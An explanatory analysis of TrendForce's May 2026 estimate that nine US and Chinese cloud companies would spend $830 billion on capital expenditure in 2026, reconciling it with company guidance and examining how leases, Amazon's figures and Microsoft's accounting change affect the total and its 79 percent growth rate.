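# TrendForce's May 2026 estimate of $830 billion in capital spending by nine cloud companies

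## What did TrendForce estimate, and which companies does it cover?

On 6 May 2026 TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, forecast that nine large technology companies would together spend about $830 billion in 2026 on servers, buildings, power equipment and other long-lasting assets. Such spending is called capital expenditure, or capex. Five of the companies are American (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). TrendForce calls them cloud service providers, or CSPs, a term for firms that rent out computing power over the internet, though it fits some of the nine better than others.

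The $830 billion estimate comes from a free TrendForce press release, *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). In it, TrendForce raised its forecast of growth over 2025 from 61 to 79 percent because several of the US companies had recently increased their public spending plans for the year. The 61 percent figure matches a February forecast, TrendForce's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026), which covered eight companies, without ByteDance. TrendForce later raised its 2026 forecast for the nine companies in the May estimate to $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

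### Capex, guidance and growth

Suppose a company buys an AI server, which has chips that speed up AI work, for $500,000 in 2026, pays at once and expects to use it for five years. The price is invented, but the lifespan is realistic, since Amazon writes off its servers over five to six years. The whole $500,000 is capex for 2026. The cash flow statement, which tracks money moving in and out of a company, records this kind of purchase as an outflow from investing activities, according to the *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), a brochure from the SEC, the US securities regulator. The company deducts the price from its profit over the five years, at $100,000 a year, which accountants call depreciation. The server's electricity and the wages of the technicians who look after it are running costs, not capex.

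The companies therefore charge most of the $830 billion of 2026 capex against their profits in later years.

AI chips are only part of this spending. Amazon (2026) reported that the original cost of the servers and networking equipment on its books rose during 2025 from $113.2 billion to $172.5 billion. Land and buildings rose from $123.0 billion to $155.1 billion, and unfinished construction from $46.6 billion to $71.7 billion.

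A company's capital spending for a given year depends on whether one counts purchases or payments. Amazon, for example, ended 2025 with $27.0 billion of property and equipment that it had acquired but not yet paid for. The total also depends on how a company treats leases. Some companies include finance leases in their capex, because these are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Operating leases count as rent and are excluded. Two companies with identical data centers and servers could therefore report different capex.

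Guidance is a company's public forecast of what it will spend or earn. Companies usually issue it with their quarterly results, often as a range. Google had just raised its 2026 capital spending guidance from $175–185 billion to $180–190 billion when TrendForce revised its total. Guidance isn't binding, and a company can change it the next quarter.

Year-over-year growth is the change in an amount from one year to the next, divided by the earlier year's amount. If a company spent $100 billion in 2025 and spends $179 billion in 2026, its spending has grown by 79 percent. The growth rate depends as much on the amount for the earlier year, called the base year, as on the forecast, and it means little unless both years' figures cover the same companies and the same kinds of spending.

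### TrendForce and its evidence

TrendForce grew out of DRAMeXchange, a service that its founder, Kevin Lin, set up in 2000 to track the memory chip market. It now has more than 200 staff. Its *About Us* page puts 47 percent of its clients in the Asia-Pacific region, 28 percent in North America and 15 percent in Europe. TrendForce (2020) said its subscribers came from the technology and financial services sectors. Memory prices are still central to what it sells. Its *Semiconductor* page lists products ranging from daily chip prices to estimates of how many servers the North American and Chinese cloud companies are buying. A biweekly bulletin on the server market costs $7,700 a year.

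TrendForce says it collects data directly from equipment manufacturers and their suppliers, then combines it with secondary sources in its models. This method can detect hardware orders that no company has announced, because a manufacturer that assembles servers for Microsoft knows what Microsoft has ordered, and the company that supplies the memory for those servers knows a good deal too. The method is less reliable for estimating spending on land, buildings and leases, which can also make up a large part of capex.

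TrendForce does not explain how it combined supplier checks with company guidance to reach $830 billion. It clearly used some guidance, because it cites the latest spending plans of Microsoft, Google and Meta. For Amazon, it gives only an expectation of more than $230 billion and does not say whose. ByteDance is private and publishes no guidance, so its share of the total must come from press reports (which have put its budget at very different levels), supplier checks or TrendForce's own judgement.

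The public release also doesn't give readers enough information to check the total. TrendForce gives amounts for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but not for Oracle or the four Chinese companies included in the sum. The release doesn't define capex either, so it is unclear whether finance leases count, or whether the total covers all of each company's investment or only its data centres.

TrendForce probably sells a fuller breakdown. The contents list of its *2Q26 AI Diamond Datasheet* (2026), a spreadsheet the firm last modified six days before the release, includes "Major CSP Capex Track" alongside estimates of the companies' server purchases, data centres and power use. The free release ends with an invitation to contact the sales department.

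### The nine companies

- Google, part of the holding company Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising in its search engine and on YouTube. It also sells computing through Google Cloud and designs its own AI chips, the TPUs.
- Amazon is the largest US online retailer. Its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage, and the company designs an AI chip named Trainium.
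- Microsoft sells Windows and the Office programs, and runs the cloud service Azure.
- Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and lives almost entirely on advertising.
- Oracle made its name in database software. It came to the cloud business later than the others and now builds large data centres for AI customers.
- ByteDance is the Chinese company behind the video apps Douyin and TikTok. It also has a cloud business, Volcano Engine.
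- Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat, publishes video games and sells cloud services.
- Alibaba combines online marketplaces with Alibaba Cloud, one of the largest cloud businesses in China.
- Baidu operates a Chinese search engine, sells AI and cloud services, and runs driverless taxis.

TrendForce's release lists "AWS", but the $230 billion beside it appears to cover all of Amazon, including its warehouses. According to *SEGMENT INFORMATION*, a note in Amazon's accounts, AWS took $96.5 billion of the $142.4 billion that Amazon added to its property and equipment in 2025. An amount of $230 billion would be growth of about 138 percent from the AWS figure, or about 62 percent from the company-wide figure. (Both percentages are calculated from Amazon's accounts and do not come from TrendForce.) TrendForce wrote of growth of "over 50%", which fits the company-wide figure far better. TrendForce's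 *Aggressive Procurement of NVIDIA GB and Rubin Racks by North American CSPs* (2026), published two weeks later, lists "Amazon" instead.

Meta is the other odd entry, because at the time of the forecast it sold little cloud service and bought much more. It builds data centres mainly to run its own apps and develop its own AI. On 1 July 2026, eight weeks after the forecast, Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a business to sell its excess computing capacity, though the plans were still in development (The News International, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power*, 2026). Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing, fell by more than 10 percent on the news, partly because Meta is one of their important customers. About a week later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed that the company was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*,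 2026).

Like TrendForce, the research firm Dell'Oro counts Meta as a cloud provider, placing it among the top four in the US with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). The grouping makes sense to suppliers. A maker of memory chips or cooling systems cares much more about how many servers a customer will order than about whether the customer rents them out or uses them to rank videos. "Hyperscaler", the industry's word for a company that runs very large data centres, describes what the group has in common better than "cloud service provider" does.

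These buyers are also few and very large. TrendForce expects the five US companies alone to account for more than 60 percent of world demand in 2026 for the GB and VR series servers that the chip designer Nvidia sells as complete racks. Several of them are trying to depend less on Nvidia. TrendForce projects that Google's demand for its own TPUs will grow by nearly 80 percent in volume in 2026, and that Trainium machines will make up over 40 percent of Amazon's AI server shipments. Meta is further behind. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports that the company will rely mainly on racks from Nvidia and its rival AMD in 2026 and roll out its own chips faster in 2027. A change of plan at any one of these companies can move the market for a whole class of components, so it makes sense for a firm with TrendForce's customers to track them together.

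### Other claims in the release

TrendForce also estimated that the five US companies had 800 to 900 data centres worldwide at the end of 2025, with AWS having the most. This count is a rough measure, since one data centre may draw many times the power of another.

TrendForce also expects the installed power capacity of data centres worldwide to reach about 155 gigawatts in 2026, some 29 percent more than in 2025. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The firm projects that AI servers will use more electricity in total than general-purpose servers for the first time in 2026.

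The 155 GW figure needs caution because the release doesn't define installed capacity. Knight Frank's *Data Centres*, a forecast from the property consultancy, puts live IT capacity worldwide at 73.6 GW in 2026, less than half as much. IT capacity normally means the power available to the computing equipment, so cooling and other overheads could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. TrendForce's other power figures are also hard to reconcile. Its 20 May release gave 18 GW as the increase in the five US companies' server power consumption in 2026, but the contents list of its *2026 AI Server Outlook* (2026), a paid report from the same month, gives 18 GW as their server power demand for the year. The list also puts the data-centre capacity they will add in 2026 at 15 GW, with a warning that shortages of grid connections and political risks may delay some of it.

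Among the Chinese companies, TrendForce named Alibaba and ByteDance as the main drivers of expansion and contrasted their approaches abroad. Alibaba is selling cloud services to customers in emerging markets, with local sites and "sovereign cloud" offerings, which are meant to keep a customer's data under the control of the customer's own country. Since announcing its expansion plans in 2025, it has opened regions (geographical clusters of data centres) in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. It now has 29 regions and 94 availability zones, which are parts of a region that can keep running when another part fails. ByteDance's expansion follows TikTok. It operates in eight countries, including the United States, Brazil and Ireland, and is investing heavily in Europe, Thailand and Malaysia. TrendForce calls ByteDance the most geographically aggressive of the Chinese providers, but it gives no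 spending figure for either company's expansion and does not say what measure it used to rank ByteDance above Alibaba.

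## Do the companies' own figures add up to $830 billion?

The companies' own figures come close to $830 billion if the sum uses Amazon's own forecast. As of early May 2026, the five US companies' plans added up to about $760 billion, which leaves about $70 billion for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. But TrendForce listed Amazon at more than $230 billion, some $30 billion above its forecast. That leaves only about $40 billion for the four Chinese companies, which is probably less than they spent in 2025.

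The table shows each company's 2025 capital spending and its outlook for 2026, in billions of dollars. Entries marked "implied" are calculated from TrendForce's growth rates or, for Oracle, from a rough conversion of fiscal years to calendar years, and are not the companies' own figures.

| Company | 2025 capex | 2026 outlook in early May | What the outlook covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 131.8 | about 200 (TrendForce: over 230) | The whole company |
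| Microsoft | about 83 (implied) | about 190 | Calendar year, including finance leases |
| Alphabet (Google) | 91.4 | 180–190 | The whole company |
| Meta | 70–73 (implied) | 125–145 | Includes principal payments on finance leases |
| Oracle | about 38 (implied) | 50 | Fiscal year to 31 May 2026 |
| ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | about 50 (implied) | 40–70 (implied) | The remainder of TrendForce's total |
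| TrendForce's total | about 464 (implied) | about 830 | All nine companies |

### Where the figures come from

In its February results, Amazon (2026) reported $131.8 billion of property and equipment purchases for 2025 and forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. Press reports often give $128 billion for 2025, which subtracts the $3.5 billion that Amazon received from property sales and incentives.

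Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025, according to RBN Energy. The midpoint of its 2026 range, $185 billion, is about 102 percent higher, which agrees with TrendForce's "exceeding 100%". TrendForce attributed the recent increases in guidance to strong AI demand. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi attributed the latest $5 billion increase more narrowly to the inclusion of investment related to Intersect, an energy and data centre developer that Alphabet had just bought.

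Microsoft (2026) expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026. Its fiscal year ends in June, so calendar 2025 straddles two fiscal years. TrendForce put the growth in Microsoft's spending at about 130 percent, which implies a 2025 figure of about $83 billion, though leases may not be treated the same way in that figure as in Microsoft's outlook.

Meta (2026) forecast capital spending of $125–145 billion for 2026. TrendForce expects Meta's spending to grow by about 85 percent, which implies about $73 billion for 2025 if 2026 spending is at the midpoint of Meta's range. In February, TrendForce had forecast that Meta would spend $124.5 billion in 2026, up 77 percent, which implies about $70 billion for 2025.

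Working backwards like this gives usable numbers. TrendForce's February forecast for Alphabet was $178.3 billion, up 95 percent, and dividing that by 1.95 gives $91.4 billion, the amount Alphabet spent. The February forecasts for Alphabet and Meta were also close to the midpoints of the companies' guidance at the time, which were $180 billion and $125 billion. Guidance midpoints are therefore a reasonable guess at what TrendForce used in the May total too.

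Oracle's figures don't match calendar years because its fiscal year runs from June to May. It spent $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and in March Oracle (2026) repeated a forecast of $50 billion for fiscal 2026. Adding five-twelfths of the fiscal 2025 amount to seven-twelfths of the fiscal 2026 forecast gives about $38 billion for calendar 2025. This assumes that Oracle spends evenly through each fiscal year, but it doesn't, because it is expanding so fast.

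Calendar 2026 is harder to estimate because seven of its months fall in fiscal 2027, and Oracle's March release forecast revenue for that year but not capex. The $50 billion is probably too low. In the 12 months to February 2026, Oracle's operations brought in $23.5 billion of cash, and its free cash flow, which is that cash minus capex, was minus $24.7 billion. The difference is $48.2 billion, so Oracle's capex was already close to $50 billion a year by February. The Next Web reported that Oracle went on to spend $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026 and forecast about $70 billion net for fiscal 2027. With the same weights, those figures would put calendar 2026 at roughly $64 billion.

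### The sum

The four largest spenders come to $740 billion with TrendForce's figure for Amazon, or $710 billion with Amazon's own. In billions of dollars, using midpoints wherever a company gave a range:

| | Amazon at 230 | Amazon at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | 740 | 710 |
| Oracle | 50 | 50 |
| Left for the four Chinese companies | 40 | 70 |
| TrendForce's total | 830 | 830 |

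Neither version is TrendForce's own breakdown. The choice between them matters most for the Chinese companies, because a $30 billion difference is about 4 percent of the total but nearly half of the larger remainder.

### The Amazon gap

Amazon had not raised its guidance when TrendForce published. On 29 April, a week earlier, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, how much the company would need to invest over the next couple of years. Jassy said he had no new update on capital and that the plan was "largely the same", according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Another analyst asked how rising memory prices could affect capital spending. Jassy said Amazon had seen the trend early and secured a significant amount of supply, and gave no higher figure.

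Investors would have noticed a further $30 billion in spending. Amazon's shares had their worst day in six months after it announced $200 billion of spending for 2026, when analysts had expected about $150 billion (Bloomberg, *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow*, 2026).

TrendForce's growth rate of "over 50%" for Amazon also points to the lower amount, $200 billion. That would be 52 percent above the $131.8 billion of purchases in 2025, or 56 percent above the $128.3 billion left after sale proceeds and incentives. With $230 billion, growth would be 75 or 79 percent, well above even the 62 percent that comes from counting equipment Amazon had yet to pay for. Growth of 75 percent is also "over 50%", but TrendForce was more exact about the other companies, giving "approximately 85%" for Meta, for example.

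Amazon's $230 billion would be growth of just over 50 percent if the 2025 total included assets acquired under operating leases. Capex normally excludes these, and nothing in TrendForce's release suggests that it counted them. Amazon acquired $19.9 billion of such assets in 2025. Adding them to its purchases gives $151.7 billion, and $230 billion is 52 percent more than that.

TrendForce may also have expected Amazon to spend more than the $200 billion it had announced. Its contacts among server makers may have seen orders too large to fit within that amount. Amazon's spending to date didn't rule this out. It spent $43.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it would have to average about $52 billion in each of the remaining quarters to reach $200 billion, and about $62 billion, or 44 percent more than in the first quarter, to reach $230 billion. But if TrendForce had deliberately forecast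 $230 billion, it should have given a higher growth rate too. My best guess is a mismatch between two numbers from different sources.

 The release itself doesn't settle the matter.

### What is left for the Chinese companies

Growth of 79 percent to $830 billion implies that the nine companies spent about $464 billion in 2025. Subtracting the five US companies' 2025 figures leaves about $50 billion for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. To match the $830 billion total, those four companies' combined spending would have to fall by about a fifth in 2026, to $40 billion, if Amazon spends $230 billion. It would have to rise by about 40 percent, to $70 billion, if Amazon spends $200 billion.

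A fall in spending is hard to believe when Alibaba and ByteDance are both expanding abroad. Press reports eventually put ByteDance's planned spending alone at as much as $70 billion. The $830 billion total is much more plausible if Amazon's spending is close to the company's own guidance.

The comparison assumes that TrendForce used the same 2025 figures in its total as in its growth rates for single companies. If TrendForce's base included Oracle's spending for fiscal 2025 instead of calendar 2025, the Chinese companies' 2025 spending would be about $65 billion. Spending of $70 billion would then be roughly flat, and a drop to $40 billion would be even steeper. If TrendForce did count Amazon's operating leases, the Chinese companies' 2025 spending would be about $28 billion, and $40 billion would be healthy growth. Rounding adds a few billion dollars of error in either direction.

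The method also tests only whether TrendForce's numbers are consistent. It cannot show what the Chinese companies spent, because their share here comes from TrendForce's total rather than their accounts.

### How close the total comes

The US companies' public guidance adds up to between $745 billion and $775 billion, counting Amazon at $200 billion and Oracle at $50 billion. That is about nine-tenths of TrendForce's total.

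If the Chinese companies spend between $50 billion and $70 billion, the total for all nine is between $795 billion and $845 billion. TrendForce's $830 billion is inside that range, so it matches the companies' plans to within about $35 billion, or 4 percent. Using a calendar-year figure for Oracle would raise the range by perhaps $14 billion. If Amazon spends $230 billion, the range becomes $825 billion to $875 billion, and TrendForce's total is near the bottom.

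This margin covers only uncertainty in adding up the companies' plans, not whether they will spend what they planned. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $131 billion in the first quarter, or 18 percent of the $710 billion they had planned for the year. They would need to average about $193 billion in each of the next three quarters. Microsoft's plan depended especially on spending late in the year. It spent $31.9 billion in the first quarter and expected to spend more than $40 billion in the second, and UBS analyst Karl Keirstead calculated that it would have to spend perhaps $120 billion in the second half. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, replied that she felt "quite good" about getting the equipment.

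### Why the $830 billion is not all AI spending

Amazon's $200 billion pays for much besides AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) listed robots, semiconductors and satellites alongside AI in *Amazon’s cloud sales are growing the most in 15 quarters*. The company also builds warehouses and delivery stations, and runs more than 550 Whole Foods supermarkets, with 100 more due in the next few years. All the large US warehouses it opens in 2026 will have its latest robots.

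Amazon added $142.4 billion to its property and equipment in 2025, and about $46 billion of that, nearly a third, was outside AWS. Of this $46 billion, $35.9 billion went to its North American retail business, $7.6 billion to its international one and $2.3 billion to corporate uses. The total outside AWS had almost doubled since 2023, while the AWS part had almost quadrupled.

If those other businesses add another $46 billion in 2026, AWS will take about $154 billion of the $200 billion. Jassy said that the money would go "predominantly" to AWS and that most of the AWS spending would be for AI. AWS's AI spending could therefore be anywhere between $77 billion and $154 billion, though it is probably well above the minimum.

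The division between AWS and the rest of Amazon is also unclear. Amazon allocates servers to its businesses by usage, so the retail share includes some computing, some of which runs AI products such as the shopping assistant Rufus. AWS still buys equipment for ordinary storage and databases. Jassy argued that AI increases demand for these too, because AI agents use a lot of conventional computing while they carry out tasks. A processor that AWS buys for this purpose could reasonably count as AI spending or as conventional spending.

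Satellites probably make up less of Amazon's capital spending than their prominence suggests. Amazon Leo, its satellite internet service, had more than 250 satellites in orbit by late April and over 20 launches planned for the year. But Amazon did not expect to start treating certain production and launch costs as capital spending until the fourth quarter of 2026.

The other US companies' spending is more concentrated on computing. Alphabet said the "overwhelming majority" of its first-quarter capex went into technical infrastructure, about 60 percent of it for servers and 40 percent for data centres and networking equipment. Roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's capex went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, and the rest on assets that should last 15 years or more.

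Computing is still a broader category than AI. Google's data centres also serve its search engine and YouTube, and Meta's serve Facebook and Instagram, where the same servers may rank posts, choose advertisements and run AI models. The companies' spending before the AI boom gives a rough idea of what this other work might cost. Alphabet (2026) put its 2022 capex at about $31 billion, a sixth of its plan for 2026. The non-AI share in 2026 could be lower than a sixth, because some of the 2022 money already went to AI, or higher, because the older services have grown since.

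Jassy said that much of the equipment AWS pays for in 2026 will go into service in later years. AWS typically spends the money 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, because it has to buy land, secure power and put up buildings before it can use the chips.

The $830 billion may not include all AI spending. Under some of Oracle's large AI contracts, customers buy the GPUs and supply them to Oracle. Those chips run in Oracle's data centres but are not part of Oracle's capex, so TrendForce's total would not include them unless the customer is another of the nine companies.

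## What does the 79 percent growth rate compare?

The 79 percent compares TrendForce's $830 billion forecast for 2026 with about $464 billion of spending in 2025. The 2026 amount includes Microsoft's long data centre leases, and the 2025 amount almost certainly leaves them out, so the growth rate is too high. With those leases in both years, the rate is about 66 percent. TrendForce has not published that rate, which comes from using Microsoft's reported 2025 spending in TrendForce's total.

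TrendForce also added ByteDance between its 61 percent and 79 percent forecasts, so the two growth rates cover different groups of companies. The addition raised the dollar total considerably but probably changed the growth rate by only a few percentage points.

### The 2025 base

The base figure of $464 billion is $830 billion divided by 1.79. If TrendForce rounded its total to the nearest $10 billion and its growth rate to the nearest whole percent, the base figure lies between $460 billion and $468 billion.

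TrendForce's later forecasts for the same nine companies imply nearly the same 2025 spending as its May estimate. According to Evertiq, the August forecast was for more than $886.7 billion after growth of about 90 percent, which implies $467 billion for 2025. The October forecast, reported by Telecompaper, was for $957 billion after growth of 106 percent, which implies $465 billion. Any problem with the 2025 figure therefore affects all three growth rates.

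Dividing February's $710 billion by 1.61 gives a smaller base, about $441 billion for eight companies. Four months earlier, in TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), the firm had expected the same eight companies to spend just over $420 billion in 2025. If it had still used $420 billion as the base in February, the same $710 billion would have meant growth of 69 percent instead of 61. (The October 2025 release also contains a growth rate of 61 percent, but that was for 2025 over 2024.)

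### From eight companies to nine

TrendForce left ByteDance out of February's total. Subtracting February's base from May's gives about $23 billion for ByteDance's spending in 2025. This estimate is weak because a small error in either of two large numbers makes a big difference to the gap between them. Rounding alone means the figure could be anywhere from $14 billion to $31 billion. The subtraction also assumes that TrendForce didn't revise its 2025 figures for the other eight companies between February and May. A 2 percent revision would move the estimate for ByteDance by another $9 billion.

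TrendForce raised its forecast for the eight companies it was already tracking. Adding ByteDance cannot explain much of the jump in the growth rate, because its $23 billion makes up only about 5 percent of the 2025 base. If ByteDance's spending stayed at $23 billion in 2026, the other eight companies would spend $807 billion, 83 percent more than in 2025. If ByteDance spent $60 billion, the others would spend $770 billion, up 75 percent. ByteDance would have to spend $120 billion for the others' growth to have stayed at 61 percent.

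The dollar totals are harder to compare because May's includes ByteDance's expected 2026 spending and February's doesn't. May's total is $120 billion higher. The forecast for the other eight companies rose by about $97 billion if TrendForce expected ByteDance to spend $23 billion, and by $60 billion if it expected ByteDance to spend $60 billion.

### Microsoft's 130 percent

The growth rate of about 130 percent that TrendForce gave for Microsoft implies spending of about $83 billion in 2025. Microsoft reported much more capex than that. It also publishes a narrower measure, the cash it paid for property and equipment, and this one does come to about $83 billion. In billions of dollars:

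| Quarter | Capex, including finance leases | Cash paid for property and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 21.4 | 16.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 24.2 | about 17 |
| July–September 2025 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| October–December 2025 | 37.5 | 29.9 |
| Calendar 2025 | 118 | about 83 |

Microsoft's $190 billion outlook is 129 percent above $83 billion, almost exactly TrendForce's growth rate, and 61 percent above $118 billion. The 61 percent figure is, by coincidence, the same as February's rate for the eight companies.

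The gap between the two measures was widest in the July–September quarter, at $15.5 billion. On its earnings call for that quarter, Microsoft attributed the gap mainly to finance leases, which came to $11.1 billion. Most of the rest was equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for. Microsoft added $6.7 billion of finance leases in the following quarter.

Microsoft confirmed in July that its outlook for 2026 includes finance leases. TrendForce therefore seems to have divided a 2026 figure with leases by a 2025 figure without them. It doesn't say where its 2025 figure came from, but the mistake would be easy to make. Cash paid for property and equipment is a standard line in the cash flow statement, where Microsoft (2026) calls it "additions to property and equipment". An analyst could take the same line from every company's accounts. This gives the right base for Alphabet's guidance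 but not for Microsoft's, which also includes finance leases.

Comparing cash payments in both years would also be fair, but it doesn't give 130 percent growth either. Microsoft paid $30.9 billion for property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. It paid $35.8 billion in the second quarter and $39.4 billion in the third, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's October results. These payments total $106 billion, about double the $53 billion it paid in the same nine months of 2025. For its payments to grow 130 percent over the full year, Microsoft would have to pay about $85 billion in the fourth quarter. In October it expected capex for that quarter to be just over $50 billion, including finance leases.

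### Growth with leases in both years

Replacing $83 billion with $118 billion for Microsoft raises the nine companies' 2025 spending from $464 billion to about $499 billion. The $830 billion forecast is 66 percent above that. Rounding in TrendForce's numbers changes the 66 percent figure by less than one percentage point. The increase from 2025 would be $331 billion instead of $366 billion.

This correction assumes that TrendForce used the same Microsoft figure in its total as in its growth rate for the company. The February forecast suggests that it did. That forecast implies total spending of $441 billion in 2025 for all eight companies. With $118 billion for Microsoft, the five US companies alone would exceed that total, at about $451 billion. With $83 billion for Microsoft, about $25 billion is left for Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

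TrendForce may have used Oracle's spending for the fiscal year that ended in May 2025. If so, the US total, counting $118 billion for Microsoft, falls to about $434 billion. That would leave about $7 billion for the three Chinese companies together, which still looks far too low for businesses of their size.

Removing the leases from 2026 gives a similar result to adding them to 2025. If Microsoft pays $45 billion in cash for property and equipment in the last quarter of 2026, its payments for the year would be about $151 billion, up 82 percent. Replacing the $190 billion in TrendForce's total with that amount, and keeping the $464 billion base, gives growth of about 71 percent for the nine companies.

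Both 66 and 71 percent are approximate. Every $10 billion of error in the base changes the growth rate by about three percentage points, and the Chinese companies' 2025 spending could easily be wrong by that much. But the Microsoft mismatch only raises the published rate, so the nine companies' spending was probably growing more slowly in 2026 than TrendForce's 79 percent, though still extremely fast.

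### How a lease gets into capex

The same building can add a great deal to a company's capex or nothing, depending on how the company pays for it. Suppose a developer offers to lease a new data centre to the company for $10 million a year over 15 years. The rent totals $150 million, but accountants discount the later payments because a payment due in ten years is worth less than one due today. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the 15 payments are worth about $104 million when the lease begins.

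If the contract is a finance lease, the tenant records a building worth $104 million and a debt of the same size. Microsoft adds the full value of such a lease to its capex in the quarter when the lease begins, although it has not yet paid that amount. The tenant pays the $10 million each year. In the first year, about $5.2 million of this is interest and $4.8 million pays down the debt. The tenant also charges the $104 million against its profits over the 15 years, about $6.9 million a year, much as it would for a building it had bought.

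If the contract is an operating lease, the tenant treats the $10 million as rent, which is a running cost, and adds nothing to capex. The lease still appears on the balance sheet, the list of what a company owns and owes. Microsoft had $24.4 billion of operating lease assets on its balance sheet at the end of March 2026.

The table shows what each method adds to Microsoft's two measures of spending in the quarter when the building opens. The purchase price is set at $104 million to keep the comparison simple.

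| How the company gets the building | Capex | Cash paid for property and equipment | Payments in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it for $104 million | $104 million | $104 million | None |
| Finance lease | $104 million | $0 | $10 million a year in interest and debt repayment |
| Operating lease | $0 | $0 | $10 million a year in rent |

US accounting rules set several tests for whether a lease is a finance lease, so a company cannot just choose the label. A lease is a finance lease if, for example, ownership passes to the tenant at the end, or if the lease covers most of the building's remaining useful life, which companies commonly take to mean 75 percent or more. The second test depends on the company's own estimate of how long the building will last.

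### Microsoft's accounting change in July 2026

On its 29 July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) announced that it had changed that estimate and now expected its data centres and office buildings to last 25 years instead of 15. The change took effect on 1 July, the start of its fiscal year. Hood said it reflected the company's operating history and how it expected to use the buildings.

A lease on a new building passes 75 percent of the building's life at just over 11 years if that life is 15 years, and at almost 19 years if it is 25. With the longer life, the 15-year lease in the example would therefore change from a finance lease to an operating lease, unless it met one of the other tests for a finance lease. The company's capex would then be $104 million lower, although it would occupy the same building and pay the same rent.

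Hood said that more of Microsoft's future data centre leases would become operating leases for this reason, and lowered the company's 2026 capex outlook from $190 billion to about $175 billion. The Associated Press article *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Microsoft's investment plans were otherwise "unchanged". The forecast no longer included about $15 billion of leases, although Microsoft still planned to use the buildings.

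The $15 billion is large compared with Microsoft's recent leasing. The company recorded $10.3 billion of finance leases in the first half of 2026 and, according to AlphaSense, another $7.4 billion in July–September even under the new estimate. The April outlook must therefore have allowed for a lot of new leases in the second half of the year.

Dan Romanoff, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, did not find the change controversial, CFO Dive reported. A longer life spreads a building's cost over more years, so annual depreciation on a $150 million building is $6 million over 25 years instead of $10 million over 15. But Hood expected only a minimal benefit to Microsoft's operating income in the new fiscal year. Most of the company's capex goes on servers and other equipment with much shorter lives, which the change did not affect.

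Although the change lowers Microsoft's capex, it may also lower free cash flow, another closely watched number. Microsoft calculates free cash flow as cash from operations minus cash paid for property and equipment. Rent on an operating lease reduces cash from operations. With a finance lease, only the interest does, because accountants class the debt repayment as financing. In the first year of the example, the operating lease reduces free cash flow by $10 million and the finance lease by about $5.2 million.

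The change creates a new mismatch in the opposite direction when measuring growth. Microsoft's $118 billion for 2025 includes leases that it classified under the old estimate, while its $175 billion outlook leaves out about $15 billion of leases that would have counted before. Those figures give growth of 48 percent, but adding the missing leases raises it to 61 percent. By late October 2026, Microsoft expected capex of about $170 billion, $20 billion less than in April, but about $15 billion of that drop came from the accounting change.

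### What else capex leaves out

Renting computing can also keep spending out of capex. The customer pays another firm by the hour or under a multiyear contract, and normally treats the payments as running costs. Meta, for example, is an important customer of CoreWeave and Nebius, and ByteDance rents computing outside China. CoreWeave and Nebius buy servers themselves, but they are not among TrendForce's nine companies, so the $830 billion does not include their purchases.

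But the boundary between renting a service and leasing equipment is blurred. A contract that gives the customer control of particular machines for most of their working life can count as a finance lease, and its value then goes into capex. At least some of Microsoft's contracts seem to work like this. The company's capex for July–September 2026 was $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Hood attributed this to delays in capacity that Microsoft was expecting from other firms. Those delays could have lowered Microsoft's capex only if some of that capacity counted towards it.

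Partners such as developers and investment funds can also own whole data centres, which they finance, build and rent to the technology company. The construction cost is then the partner's capex. The technology company reports capex only for equipment it buys itself, unless its contract for the building counts as a finance lease.

Capex also leaves out commitments to spend in later years. For example, Microsoft records a finance lease only when the lease begins, so a lease it signs in 2026 for a data centre that opens in 2028 adds nothing to its 2026 capex. Chips ordered in 2026 for delivery in 2028 add nothing to that year's capex either.

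Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, Herrera reported from the company's share prospectus. That averages nearly $7 billion a year.

Anthropic is not one of TrendForce's nine companies, and the contract adds nothing to Microsoft's capex until Microsoft buys or leases equipment to fulfil it. Adding the $44.9 billion to the $830 billion would count some of the same computing twice, once when Microsoft pays for the servers and again when Anthropic pays to use them.

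## How much of the increase is higher prices?

Higher prices probably account for about a third of the increase in spending that TrendForce forecast in May. This estimate applies Microsoft's figures to all nine companies, because Microsoft was the only one of the four largest spenders to give a dollar figure for the effect of higher component prices. TrendForce's research on memory prices, published in August, suggests a bigger effect, but it is hard to reconcile with the firm's server forecasts.

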